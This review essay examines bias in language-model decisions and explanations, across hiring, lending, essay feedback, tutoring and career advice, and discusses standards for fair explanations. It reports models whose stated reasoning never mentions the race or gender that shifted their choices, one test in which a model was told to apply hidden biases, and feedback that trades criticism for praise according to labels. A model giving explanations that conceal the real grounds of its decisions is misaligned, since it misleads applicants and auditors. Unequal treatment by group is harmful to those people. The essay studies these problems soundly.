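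Models' explanations can also omit the influence of race and gender in more realistic tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), models screened real résumés under different names. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 offered interviews to Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The researchers read the model's reasoning for the 63 résumés on which the decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found that it never acknowledged either. The prompts had told the model not to discriminate, which may have discouraged it from mentioning race or gender without stopping them from influencing its decisions.

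*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined 3,236 sentencing outputs from six models. On average, the models recommended longer sentences for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants. The gap was concentrated in cases where sexual orientation was prominent in the context, and stating general legal principles in the prompt reduced but did not eliminate it. No explanation explicitly mentioned sexual orientation. This does not show that the explanations were equal in quality, because they could still have differed in other ways, such as how seriously they described the offence.

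### Searching for unmentioned biases

These experiments tested an attribute that the researchers already suspected of affecting decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for such attributes. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests candidates. For each one, software writes two versions of many applications, one that makes the attribute prominent and one that removes or reverses it. The model under test decides on both versions.

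An attribute has to meet two conditions to count as an unmentioned bias. The first is that it shifts decisions consistently in one direction. Suppose a model considers 1,000 applications under both a woman's and a man's name. It accepts 60 only under the woman's name and 25 only under the man's, and decides the other 915 the same way under both names. The gap in acceptance rates is (60 − 25)/1,000, or 3.5 percentage points. If the 85 changed decisions were ordinary variation, they should split roughly evenly. Flipping a fair coin 85 times would give a split at least as uneven as 60 to 25 less than once in a thousand attempts. This is McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues made stricter to account for the number of attributes they tested.

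The second condition is that the model cites the attribute as a reason in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed, so "unmentioned" means rarely mentioned. In the example of minority religion and loans, the model cited religion in 12.4 percent of those cases.

In hiring, the search found unmentioned gender biases in five of the seven models, all favouring women, and unmentioned racial biases in five, all favouring Black applicants. The gaps ranged from 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. The largest gaps in loans and university admissions were 6 points. The search also found less familiar influences, including a preference for formal writing in loan applications and, in one model, for Spanish speakers applying for a job that did not require Spanish.

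To test their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or penalise particular attributes without saying so. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 that the model had been told to state openly. However, rewriting an application can change more than the intended attribute. A filter for this problem removed 42 percent of the candidate attributes, but some flawed comparisons may have passed it.

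Models also differ in how much they disclose. GPT-4.1 mentioned one attribute related to race in 6 percent of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5 percent. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Mentioning race did not make Grok's decisions neutral. But an auditor who ranked models by how rarely they mentioned race could prefer one that was less open rather than fairer.

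Even-handed explanations are good evidence of fair decisions only if unfair decisions usually come with uneven explanations, and these results suggest that they often do not. Someone who checked the loan responses for mentions of religion would have missed about seven of every eight cases where the decision changed, while a comparison of approval rates revealed the gap.

### Whom hiring decisions favour

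In most recent tests, language models favour women over men and Black applicants over White ones when the applicants are otherwise identical. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested fourteen models, each on 24,024 pairs of applicants. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, advanced applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often and men 1.92 points more often. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those nine results are not significant after correction for multiple tests. Ten of the twelve later models tested on gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

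The paper describes this as a reversal between generations of models, but it tested only one model from the earlier generation. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant race or gender gap. Because the prompt required a one-word answer, the results do not show what reasons the models would have given.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) is the broadest study, covering 29 models and 177 occupations, with 70,800 choices between two candidates for each model. The résumés stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. The table shows how often each group succeeded relative to otherwise identical applicants, both with the 20 models trained to follow instructions and with human employers in earlier field experiments.

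| Comparison | Human employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women 4% more often | Women 13% more often |
| Black and White applicants | Black applicants 32% less often | Black applicants 9% more often |
| Disabled and non-disabled applicants | Disabled applicants 41% less often | Disabled applicants 6% less often |

The two columns are not fully comparable because the employers in the field experiments decided whether to respond to an application, while the models had to choose between two candidates whose demographic details were stated.

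Wang and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to post-training, when developers adapt a model to instructions and human preferences. Across ten pairs of models from before and after this stage, the advantage for women grew by 396 percent, the advantage for Black candidates by 413 percent and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152 percent. But the earlier versions had given almost no weight to anything in the résumé, and post-training also increased the weight on every qualification by 235 to 352 percent. Relative to qualifications, the advantage for women therefore grew by between 10 and 48 percent, and the penalty for disability shrank by between 25 and 44 percent.

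The direction of the bias also depends on the task. Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men, while most tests of interview decisions find an advantage for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) points to earlier work in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements when it screened résumés, and suggests that the wording of the advertisement may affect which sex benefits. Someone who read only the explanations would miss the bias, and could not safely guess from past discrimination which group it favoured.

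## Do models write differently to people when told who they are?

Most of the rationales in these hiring experiments described an applicant to a recruiter. Refusal letters and essay comments go directly to the applicant or student, and a model may write differently when it is given information about that reader. Researchers have tested this mainly with essay feedback, maths explanations and career advice. Models change what they praise and correct when a prompt states a student's race, sex or disability, but the effects are weaker when it gives only a name.

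Feedback and advice don't give the reasons for a fixed decision, so these experiments cannot show directly whether explanations are fair. They are still the closest evidence on tone and depth. Like a good refusal letter, comments on an essay tell the reader what was good, what fell short and what to do next. The experiments also change only the description of the reader and keep the essay or question the same. But their prompts often invite the model to adapt to the reader, which a prompt for a decision letter need not do.

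### Identical essays, different students

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like shape on Mars is a natural landform. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) played the part of an English teacher and commented on passages from each essay, with instructions to give feedback that would "best address the student's needs".

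The researchers then added one sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American", and generated feedback on the same essay again. Other versions described the student as Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated, low-achieving, learning-disabled or an English language learner. They compared most of these versions with one that used a contrasting label, such as White, male, motivated or high-achieving. They compared the learning-disabled and English language learner versions with the prompt that had no label.

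To find out what had changed, Tan and colleagues compared how often each word appeared under the two labels. Suppose "great" appears 300 times per 100,000 words of feedback to students labelled Black and 200 times per 100,000 to students labelled White. The odds of a word are the number of times it appears divided by the number of other words, so the odds of "great" are 300/99,700 for the first group and 200/99,800 for the second. The first is 1.5 times the second. The natural logarithm of this ratio is 0.41, and it would be -0.41 if the two groups were swapped.

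We then check whether chance could explain the difference. The standard error of the log ratio is roughly √(1/300 + 1/200) = 0.091, so the difference is 0.41/0.091 = 4.5 standard errors from zero. A word that appeared three times under one label and twice under the other would have the same ratio but be only 0.4 standard errors from zero. Tan and colleagues kept words that appeared at least 30 times and were more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also added imaginary occurrences of each word to its counts under both labels, in proportion to its overall frequency, which makes the results for rare words more stable.

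They then removed words about the essay topics and listed the 20 strongest words that were significant in more than one model. The table gives some examples.

| Label | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| Black | great, excellent, powerful, our | should, evidence, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic | English, vocabulary, cultural, family | evidence, reasoning, counterargument |
| Asian | culture, respect, academic, great | evidence, claim, counterargument |
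| Female | love, wonderful, appreciate, empathy | specific, explain, data |
| Learning disability | great, let's, easier, simpler | reasoning, analysis, vague |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, love, interesting | clarity, structure, strengthen |
| English language learner | spelling, verb, English, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning |
| Low achievement | spelling, error, grammar, unclear | compelling, nuanced, depth |

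Tan and colleagues conclude that students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received more praise and less constructive criticism. They base this on the word lists and sample comments, not on a count of critical comments, and the support is uneven. Words of praise stand out on the lists for Black, female and learning-disabled students, but the list for Hispanic students is more about English and family. Feedback for Hispanic students often resembled feedback for English learners, although the models had read the same essays under the label "White".

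The models also wrote less about the ideas of English learners and low achievers. Their feedback to these groups was colder and corrected spelling and grammar more often.

### How large were the changes?

Tan and colleagues measured size as the share of the feedback made up of the 20 words on each list. They excluded very common words, such as "the", and words about the essay topics. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

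| Label | Share with no label | Change with this label | Change with the contrasting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.04% | +1.87 | +0.35 (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.71% | +2.01 | +0.31 (White) |
| Asian | 2.45% | +1.44 | +0.32 (White) |
| Female | 6.08% | +0.58 | -0.35 (male) |
| Learning disability | 3.26% | +3.33 | none tested |
| English language learner | 4.91% | +3.83 | none tested |
| Unmotivated | 5.80% | +4.26 | +0.96 (motivated) |
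| Low achievement | 10.61% | +2.37 | -4.25 (high achievement) |

With the label "Black", the share nearly tripled, from about 1% of words to about 3%. The label "White" also raised it slightly, so part of the change comes from mentioning race at all. The label "female" changed the share by only about a tenth of its starting value.

These figures probably overstate the changes, because the researchers picked words that were more common under a label and then counted them in the same feedback, which almost guaranteed an increase. Picking the words from half of the essays and counting them in the other half would give a fairer estimate. The word lists for race and sex depended on the topic. When Tan and colleagues analysed the two writing assignments separately, only 24 to 38 percent of the top words for these labels matched, compared with 63 to 72 percent for labels about learning needs and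 motivation. However, many of the words that did not match were near-synonyms.

Ordinary variation between generated texts is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Each label has 2,400 sets of feedback, the comparison accounts for direction, and random differences would not produce similar themes in four models.

### When praise replaces criticism

Psychologists had found the same pattern in people. Harber (1998), in *Feedback to Minorities*, led White undergraduates to believe they were commenting on an essay by a Black or a White fellow student. They were less critical when they thought the writer was Black.

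*Students' race and teachers' social support affect the positive feedback bias* (Tsang, Gengaro and colleagues, 2012) repeated the test with schoolteachers. The participants were 113 White teachers from two school districts, according to Live Science's *'Positive Bias' May Be Hurting Minority Students*. Those who thought the student was Latino gave more praise and less criticism. Teachers who thought the student was Black did this only if they lacked support from colleagues and administrators, according to Rutgers University's *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?*

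The closest parallel to the language-model results is an experiment in *The conflicted language of interracial feedback* (Reeves, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2019). White undergraduates commented on a poor essay attributed to a Black or a White student. Comments to the Black writer contained more praise and more encouragement to pursue a career in writing, but they also used simpler and less analytic vocabulary, more personal pronouns and more positive emotion words. The word lists for Black and female students in Tan and colleagues' study similarly combine praise with "we" and "our".

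Tan and colleagues suggest that the models echo these human habits because they learn from human writing, but their experiment does not test the cause. Teachers also do not always praise minority students more. A meta-analysis by Tenenbaum and Ruck, summarised by Union College, found that teachers directed more positive and neutral speech, such as encouragement and questions, at White students than at Black and Latino students (d = 0.21), but about the same amount of criticism (d = 0.02). Both findings may be right, because everyday classroom talk differs from written comments on one essay.

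Praise itself can help students. Park (2024), in *Positive feedback as a lever to boost students' STEM outcomes*, compared university students who received only their exam score with students who also received a message that they had done well. The message helped, especially for students from racial and ethnic minorities. In that experiment, the praise was added to the score and did not replace any advice. The risk in the essay feedback is that a student hears that a personal story is powerful and never learns that the argument lacks evidence.

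The same can happen in an explanation of a decision. Suppose two applicants are rejected because they lack a required licence. One gets a letter that admires their inspiring career and wishes them well, while the other gets a letter that bluntly names the missing licence. A sentiment score like the one in Veldanda's study would rate the first letter higher, but only the second applicant learns what to do before applying again. A warmer explanation can therefore be worse, so an auditor needs to look at the content before deciding which group a difference in tone favours.

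### Feedback to girls and boys

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested the effect of gender in two ways, using 600 student essays and six models. In the first experiment, they changed gendered words within the essays, so that "he" became "she" and "cowboys" became "cowgirls". In the second, they left the essays unchanged and told the models that the student was John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school, or Alex at a mixed school.

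Du and colleagues converted the feedback into embeddings and measured the distance between the sets. They compared this distance with the distance after shuffling the labels, and also reran 300 unchanged essays as a baseline. Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback of all six models (d = 0.26 to 0.29), but changing female words to male ones had no significant effect on this measure.

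The effect of the author's gender varied much more across models. It was large in Llama 3 8B (d = 1.19), medium in GPT-4o mini (0.62) and small in GPT-5 mini (0.20). Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 showed no effect.

In all these significant shifts, the distance rose above the shuffled average by between 0.007 and 0.030, compared with at most 0.0003 in repeat runs on unchanged essays. But two sets of comments on the same essay should be much more alike than comments on different essays, yet GPT-5 mini's repeat runs were 0.1610 apart, almost as far as its shuffled feedback, at 0.1612. The calculation may have compared whole collections of feedback instead of matched essays. If so, the results show that the collections differ, but not how much one student's feedback would change.

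Some of the distance may have little to do with bias. Feedback often quotes the essay, so comments on "cowgirls" will differ from comments on "cowboys" even if the advice is the same. Greetings such as "Hi Emily" and "Hi John" also make the feedback differ. The description of the author combines a name, a pronoun and a type of school, and any of the three could be responsible for the differences.

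Du and colleagues also read examples and calculated text statistics from samples of 50, because a distance cannot show who got the better feedback. They report that feedback to boys offered more choice ("You could...") and that feedback to girls gave more instructions ("Avoid..."). However, GPT-4o mini's rate of wording that supports the student's autonomy was similar for both, at 28.0 per 100 words for boys and 27.1 for girls. It was 25.5 for Alex, the student at the mixed school. The difference between boys and girls is weak evidence of a disadvantage for girls, because both differed more from Alex than from each other.

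### Simpler explanations for some students

Explanations can also differ in difficulty. In *Language, Caste, and Context*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked four models to explain maths and science problems to imaginary students preparing for engineering entrance exams. They sampled 100 Indian profiles, which combined caste, income, language of schooling and four other attributes, and 100 American profiles, which included race, income and type of college. In one task, the models chose the most suitable of five explanations. In the other, they wrote their own explanations, and the researchers estimated the school grade level of each by averaging the scores from three readability formulas.

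Income had the most consistent effect. Richer students received more complex explanations, with effect sizes (d) between 0.30 and 0.53 in the main tests. The effects were smaller for caste (0.15 to 0.23) and gender (0.12 to 0.20). In the choice task, 90 to 100 percent of the Indian profiles with the most advanced explanations described students from English-language schools, while 70 to 90 percent of those with the simplest explanations described students who had studied in Hindi or another regional language.

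The gap in school grades for an effect of this size depends on how much the explanations vary. The standard deviations range from about 0.7 to 3.0 grades, so a d of 0.5 corresponds to a gap of a third of a grade to one and a half grades. In one of the exceptions, among the American profiles, GPT-OSS 20B gave its simplest explanations of the Indian exam problems to a White, high-income man at a private college.

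Gupta and colleagues also say that students with several disadvantages receive explanations up to 14 grades simpler. That figure is the full range of GPT-4o's scores for Indian profiles on the general maths problems, from 6.0 to 20.2, rather than a typical gap. The largest gap among male students is also 14.2 grades, so both extremes came from male profiles. Because the figure compares two explanations for male students, which may also cover different areas of maths, it doesn't measure how much simpler the explanations for disadvantaged students were.

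The prompt also asked for an explanation "suitable for this student's background and learning level". The models had no test scores or past work to go on, so they could follow this instruction only by guessing from caste, income or schooling. The experiment is therefore a good test of what models assume about people, but it doesn't reliably show what they would do without such an instruction. Simpler text is not always worse, and adapting to a reader can be legitimate when the reader needs or wants it.

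### Career advice

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026), the user states their own identity. Each of 30 requests for career advice began with a phrase such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". The eight identities combined younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B each answered every version once, in a fixed format of about 120 to 150 words.

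Neither model refused anyone, so a test that looked only at refusals would have found equal treatment. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues then compared the wording, using signed differences between answers to the same request. They list three differences with p-values below 0.05:

| Model and measure | Lower score | Higher score | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, hedging | Older US-born women | Younger US-born men | 0.33 | 0.012 |
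| GPT-4, hedging | Older US-born women | Younger immigrant men | 0.37 | 0.033 |
| Llama, sentiment | Older immigrant women | Younger immigrant men | 0.20 | 0.047 |

Eight identities form 28 pairs, so testing sentiment and hedging alone in both models takes 28 × 2 × 2 = 112 comparisons. If identity had no effect, five or six of these would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The researchers did not correct for this and describe the results as exploratory. The comparisons also overlap, and both hedging results in the table involve older US-born women. If GPT-4 happened to hedge very little in its answers to that group, the group would differ from several others at once.

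The hedging gaps are small. The researchers define the score as hedges per 100 words, but every published average is a multiple of 1/30, apart from rounding, which suggests the score is actually the number of hedges per answer, averaged over thirty answers. GPT-4's averages of 0.40 and 0.73 would then mean 12 hedges in thirty answers to older US-born women and 22 in thirty answers to younger US-born men. The difference is ten words such as "might" in about 4,500 words of advice. The study shows how to look for differences after a model agrees to help, but it does not establish that any group gets more tentative advice.

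Scores for hedging and sentiment would also miss a change in the reasons given. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) examined six models' replies to people in distress, some of whom mentioned their identity. The replies attributed the distress to the person's identity more often when that identity was marginalised. In one example, "financial worries" became "your immigration status". Immigrants were the most likely to receive such an explanation, but among the least likely to be offered support specific to their identity. A model explaining a refused loan could similarly replace a fact in the file with an assumption about the applicant's group.

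### Labels, names and other cues

Most of these results come from prompts that state the person's identity outright. Tan and colleagues also generated feedback using only names, such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. Black names still raised the share of words from the list for Black students. Names that were not White or not male slightly raised the share of words associated with learning disabilities and low motivation. But these effects were smaller, less consistent and noisier than those of explicit labels. Similarly, when Tonneau and colleagues compared cues, models responded almost identically to Black and White names but often differently to explicit labels.

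For race and religion, names are usually a more realistic test than explicit statements. Nearly every job or loan application has a name on it, and few contain a sentence stating the applicant's race. Haq and Saldías (2026) point out in *Dialect vs Demographics* that people rarely tell a chatbot their race. The strongest evidence on race in this area therefore comes from the less common situation, in which the text states the person's race.

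Explicit labels are more realistic for other attributes. Application files often state a person's age or sex. Tan and colleagues note that a school's feedback tool may be connected to a system that holds students' learning needs, past achievement and demographics. A model could then receive the label "learning disability" or "English language learner" without a teacher typing it. These labels had some of the largest effects in their study.

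Models can also infer identity from the way a person writes. Haq and Saldías compared stated identities with dialect and found that the two cues affected the models' responses differently, including how often the models refused to answer. Researchers therefore can't predict the effect of a dialect by scaling down the effect of a stated identity.

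## When is a different explanation unfair?

A difference between the explanations given to different groups is not unfair by itself, since simpler wording can help some readers but leave others with less information than they need. One of the two main standards of fairness requires explanations to be the same for every group, while the other requires them to be equally useful, even if that means writing them differently.

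Suppose that a lender refuses two applicants with identical finances. Each earns $4,000 a month and spends $1,800 of it on existing debts. That is 45 percent of their income, and the lender's limit is 40 percent. One applicant works in a bank. The other has recently moved to the country and reads little English. The lender has three possible letters:

- **Technical:** "Your debt-to-income ratio of 45 percent exceeds our underwriting threshold of 40 percent."
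- **Plain:** "You pay $1,800 a month on your debts. Our limit for your income is $1,600. If you bring your payments down to that, you can apply again."
- **Empty:** "We are sorry that we cannot offer you a loan. Thank you for choosing us."

The banker can work out the $1,600 from the technical letter, but the newcomer may not understand it at all. The plain and empty letters are about equally easy to read, so a reading-grade formula would not show that only the plain letter gives a reason.

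### The same explanation for every group

Balagopalan and colleagues, who measured fidelity gaps in conventional models, argued that the quality of an explanation should not depend on a person's group. Popoola and Sheppard set a stricter condition, which applies to the explanation itself:

P(E | X = x, A = a) = P(E | X = x, A = b)

Here *E* is the explanation, *X* is the set of facts relevant to the decision and *A* is the person's group. Among people with the same relevant facts, each explanation must be equally likely in every group. The lender could still send the plain letter to 70 percent of people with these finances and the technical letter to the rest, as long as the split is the same in every group.

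Popoola and Sheppard add five axioms that a fair system should satisfy.

| Axiom | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Process consistency | Similar people get similar explanations, whatever their group |
| Counterfactual stability | Changing only a person's group leaves the explanation almost unchanged |
| Distributional parity | The overall mix of explanations is about the same in each group |
| Actionability symmetry | Getting from refusal to approval costs each group about the same on average |
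| Epistemic accessibility | Each group is equally able to understand, contest and act on its explanations |

Some of these axioms go beyond the original condition. Distributional parity compares whole groups without holding the relevant facts fixed. If refused applicants in one group have more debt, accurate letters to that group will mention debt more often. The lender would then violate this axiom even if it treated people with the same finances alike. Actionability symmetry has the same problem, because people with more debt have more to repay.

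The sameness condition can also be too easy to meet. A lender that sends everyone the empty letter satisfies it perfectly.

### An equally useful explanation

Popoola and Sheppard call the aim of the fifth axiom "epistemic fairness". An explanation is epistemically fair if everyone who receives it is equally able to understand, challenge and respond to the decision.

Popoola and Sheppard describe several ways in which explanations with equivalent content can still serve people unequally. A lender might tell one applicant "your credit score is insufficient" and another that 50 more points would change the decision. Some people may be unable to take the recommended step. They also cite research showing that the effect of an explanation's complexity on comprehension depended on the reader's education, and that people from marginalised groups were less likely to challenge an algorithm's explanation.

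No letter can make everyone equally able to respond. If the newcomer can't spare $200 a month to pay down debt, or is afraid to argue with a bank, better wording won't remove the obstacle. It is more realistic to require that each reader learn the reason for the decision, what would change it and how to challenge it, in a form they can understand.

The table applies both standards to the two applicants.

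| What the lender sends | Same for every group? | Equally useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical letter to both | Yes | No, the newcomer may not understand it |
| Plain letter to both | Yes | Roughly, if the newcomer can read it |
| Technical letter to the banker, plain letter to the newcomer, who asked for it | Only if the request counts as a relevant fact | Yes |
| Technical letter to the banker, empty letter to the newcomer | No | No |

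Sending everyone a plain letter with all the important facts often avoids the conflict. But it can't help a reader who needs a translation, and some readers want technical detail that would confuse others. In those cases the lender has to send different letters or accept that a single letter will be less useful to some readers.

Bairy and Schwammberger distinguish explanation bias, which can be desirable, from explanation unfairness. On this view, writing a letter more simply for a newcomer could be a desirable bias, whereas leaving out the reason for the decision would be unfair. The distinction is useful, but deciding whether a particular letter is unfair still requires a standard, such as whether the explanations are equally useful to their readers.

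### Asking what a reader needs, or guessing

Whether the third row of the table passes the sameness test depends on what counts as a relevant fact. Popoola and Sheppard exclude protected attributes and facts that stand in for them (proxies). A request for plain English is closely linked to national origin, so a strict reading would exclude it too, ruling out an adjustment that their fifth axiom seems to require.

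A reader's request is a relevant reason to give a different explanation, so granting it is not in itself unfair. Suppose 30 percent of refused applicants in group B ask for plain English, compared with 5 percent in group A, and the lender grants every request. Group B then receives six times as many plain letters per refused applicant, although anyone in group A who asked would get one too. An auditor without a record of the requests could mistake this difference for discrimination.

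Now suppose the lender doesn't ask and sends the plain letter to everyone with a name typical of group B. With 1,000 refused applicants in each group, 300 people who need the plain letter get it, and so do 700 who don't need it. Another 50 people in group A need it but don't get it.

The harm depends on whether the simplified letter leaves out details. If it doesn't, the 700 lose little, though they may resent the assumption about their English. If it does, all 1,000 people in group B get less information because of their names. The experiments by Gupta and colleagues, in which models had to guess a student's level, illustrate this risk.

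A stated need is therefore a much better reason than an inferred one for giving a different explanation, but it doesn't justify every difference. A student who discloses a learning disability may want shorter sentences and still want to hear that the essay lacks evidence.

### Reasons and respect

Researchers who study fairness at work have long separated the treatment people receive from the outcome they get. In 1986 Robert Bies and Joseph Moag introduced interactional justice, which concerns how people are treated while a decision is carried out. Jerald Greenberg later divided it into informational justice, which concerns whether people get adequate reasons, and interpersonal justice, which concerns whether they are treated with respect. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) reviews 25 years of research on how the different kinds of justice are related and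 what each affects.

The classification is not settled, and some researchers treat explanations as part of procedural justice, the fairness of the decision-making process (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005, *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*). Separating reasons from respect is still useful for judging letters. The lender's letter is polite but uninformative. A note reading "Debts too high. Limit $1,600" would give a reason, but curtly. Essay feedback that replaces criticism with praise is, like the lender's letter, respectful but gives little information.

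Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe an early experiment in which business students read about a manager's questionable conduct. The half who also read an excuse for it judged the manager to be fairer than the others did. In a follow-up, students recalled their own boss refusing a request. Those who rated the boss's explanation as more adequate reported less anger and resentment.

Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, combined 54 independent samples and found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was. They also affected cooperation, retaliation (such as complaints or theft) and withdrawal (such as quitting). The benefits were greater when the outcome was unfavourable, as it is for a refused applicant.

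These results support the view that reasons matter apart from outcomes, but they don't show how much a slightly worse explanation matters. Many of the experiments compared an explanation with none. In the field studies, researchers usually asked employees whether an event had been explained adequately, and those who were already angry may have been more likely to say no.

A favourable reaction is also a poor test of an explanation's quality. Shaw and colleagues found that excuses, which deny responsibility, worked better than justifications, which accept responsibility but defend the decision. A lender might therefore placate applicants by blaming "the system", even if its own managers had set the debt limit.

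### Does wording matter if the decision is the same?

A lender could object that unequal letters harm nobody, since it would have refused both applicants anyway. This objection is somewhat persuasive when the differences are trivial, such as one extra "might" in a letter.

But a refusal is often not the last decision. Return to the hypothetical model from the start, which rejects both groups equally often but gives a useful reason to 80 percent of those rejected in group A and 40 percent in group B. Suppose that 20 percent of people who get a useful reason later apply again and succeed, compared with 5 percent of those who don't. The eventual success rates are

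group A: 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 17 percent

group B: 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 11 percent

The six-point gap is the difference in access to useful reasons (40 points) multiplied by the benefit of having one (15 points). The size of that benefit is a factual question. If useful reasons made no difference to what people did next, the gap would be zero and this reply to the objection would fail.

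Information changes what people do in other settings. *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos, 2017) cites a study in which a second notice about a US tax credit, sent only months after the first, led many more people to claim it. The notice did not change who was eligible. The paper also cites evidence that information about applications and costs affects whether people enrol in college.

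Another reply is that a disrespectful explanation is unfair in itself, whatever its effect on later decisions. If a lender addressed one group courteously and another with contempt, most people would think it had wronged the second group even if nobody's finances changed. Because this is a moral claim, evidence about later applications can't refute it. But it covers only differences that express disrespect, not a random change of synonym.

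### Unequal language from people

Police traffic stops provide some of the clearest evidence that language can be unequal even when outcomes are comparable. *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2017) analysed 981 stops of Black and White drivers in Oakland, California, in April 2014. The recordings contained 36,738 usable remarks by 245 officers.

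The researchers asked 70 people to rate 414 of the remarks without telling them the driver's race. The raters scored remarks to Black drivers 0.23 points lower for respect on a four-point scale. The researchers then built a statistical model that predicted these ratings from features such as apologies, thanks and formal titles, and applied it to all the remarks. The model's predictions matched the average rater's scores about as closely as the raters' scores matched one another.

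Officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers even after the researchers controlled for the outcome of the stop (a warning, a citation or an arrest) and whether the officer searched the driver. The result was essentially the same in the 781 stops without a search or arrest. The gap was not due to a few hostile officers and did not depend on the officer's race.

The average gap was small, with a standardised coefficient of 0.05, but the gap was larger at the extremes. White drivers were 57 percent more likely to hear a remark from the most respectful tenth, and Black drivers were 61 percent more likely to hear one from the least respectful tenth.

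Because the stops were not an experiment, the drivers' behaviour may explain part of the gap. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since the gap was already present in the first 5 percent of each encounter. *The thin blue waveform* (Camp and others, 2021), a follow-up, also found racial disparities in officers' tone of voice and concluded that these undermine trust in the police.

In a randomised test, Giulietti and colleagues emailed simple questions to 19,079 local offices, including libraries, school districts and sheriffs, using two distinctively White names and two distinctively Black ones. The offices answered 71.7 percent of the emails with White names and 68.0 percent of those with Black names. Of the replies to White names, 73.5 percent included a greeting or the sender's name, compared with 67.9 percent of the replies to Black names. Replies to the two groups did not differ in length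 or speed.

Fewer Black senders got a reply, so the two sets of replies are not perfectly comparable. Some offices that answered only White senders might have been unusually friendly, which would explain part of the gap in greetings but not all of it. Suppose that every office that answered a Black sender would also have answered a White one, and that all the extra replies to White senders were cordial. Without those extra replies, the White figure would be about 72.1 percent, still 4.2 points above the Black figure.

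The equal length suggests that senders who got a reply received similar amounts of information, although the researchers did not compare the content. The replies appear to have differed more in how respectful they were than in the reasons they gave.

### How readers respond to AI explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that length and hedging change how people judge text from a language model. Participants saw quiz questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. In the main comparison, 179 participants read explanations that varied in length and in whether they began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure".

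Hedging lowered readers' confidence in the answer, and longer explanations raised it. But the extra length did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, readers of long explanations would rate the correct one higher 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Readers who saw only the answer and the expression of confidence would do so 57 percent of the time, which is not meaningfully different from 54 percent.

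If a lender sent one group longer and more confident letters, it is unclear which group would benefit. Readers of those letters might trust the decision more and be less likely to challenge a mistake, while a hedged letter might prompt someone to ask for a review.

The differences in length in this experiment were also much larger than those in most tests for group bias. The long explanations typically had 40 to 80 more words than the short ones, while the average difference between women and men in Veldanda's study was 17 words. All the participants were native English speakers, so the results don't show how the newcomer in the loan example would respond.

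Warmth and personal tailoring have less predictable effects. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment with 407 people in which an AI assistant argued against experts' advice on the budget for a fictional flood barrier. The assistant always made the same arguments, but some versions added warmth (praise and emojis), tailoring (analogies from the participant's work or hobbies), or both. Warmth and tailoring each made the assistant less persuasive than the plain, neutral version, though using both restored some of the lost persuasiveness. Neither detectably changed how often people followed the assistant in their final decision. So a warmer letter to one group would not necessarily make that group more accepting of a refusal.

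Content may matter more than tone when the reader needs to spot an error. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, a 2026 user study, found that ordinary explanations could make people more likely to trust a wrong answer. Explanations that gave the answer's strengths and weaknesses produced the least false trust, especially among people who were unsure they could solve the problem themselves. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that explaining how a language model works had no significant effect on people's trust in it or their confidence in deciding whether to rely on its health information. If the same holds for loans, a general account of how credit scoring works would be a poor substitute for the reason behind a particular decision.

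Readers also differ in what they find fair. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019) showed more than 160 people four styles of explanation for a conventional model's decisions. Some styles made the system seem less fair than others, and people's reactions depended partly on their existing views about algorithms. People who receive the same letter may therefore not trust it equally.

### What happens after the letter

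None of these experiments measured whether unequal AI explanations change who appeals, applies again or improves. Veldanda, Van den Bulck and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues compared only the texts. Steyvers and colleagues and Yazan and colleagues studied readers, but the texts did not explain decisions about the readers' own jobs, loans or grades.

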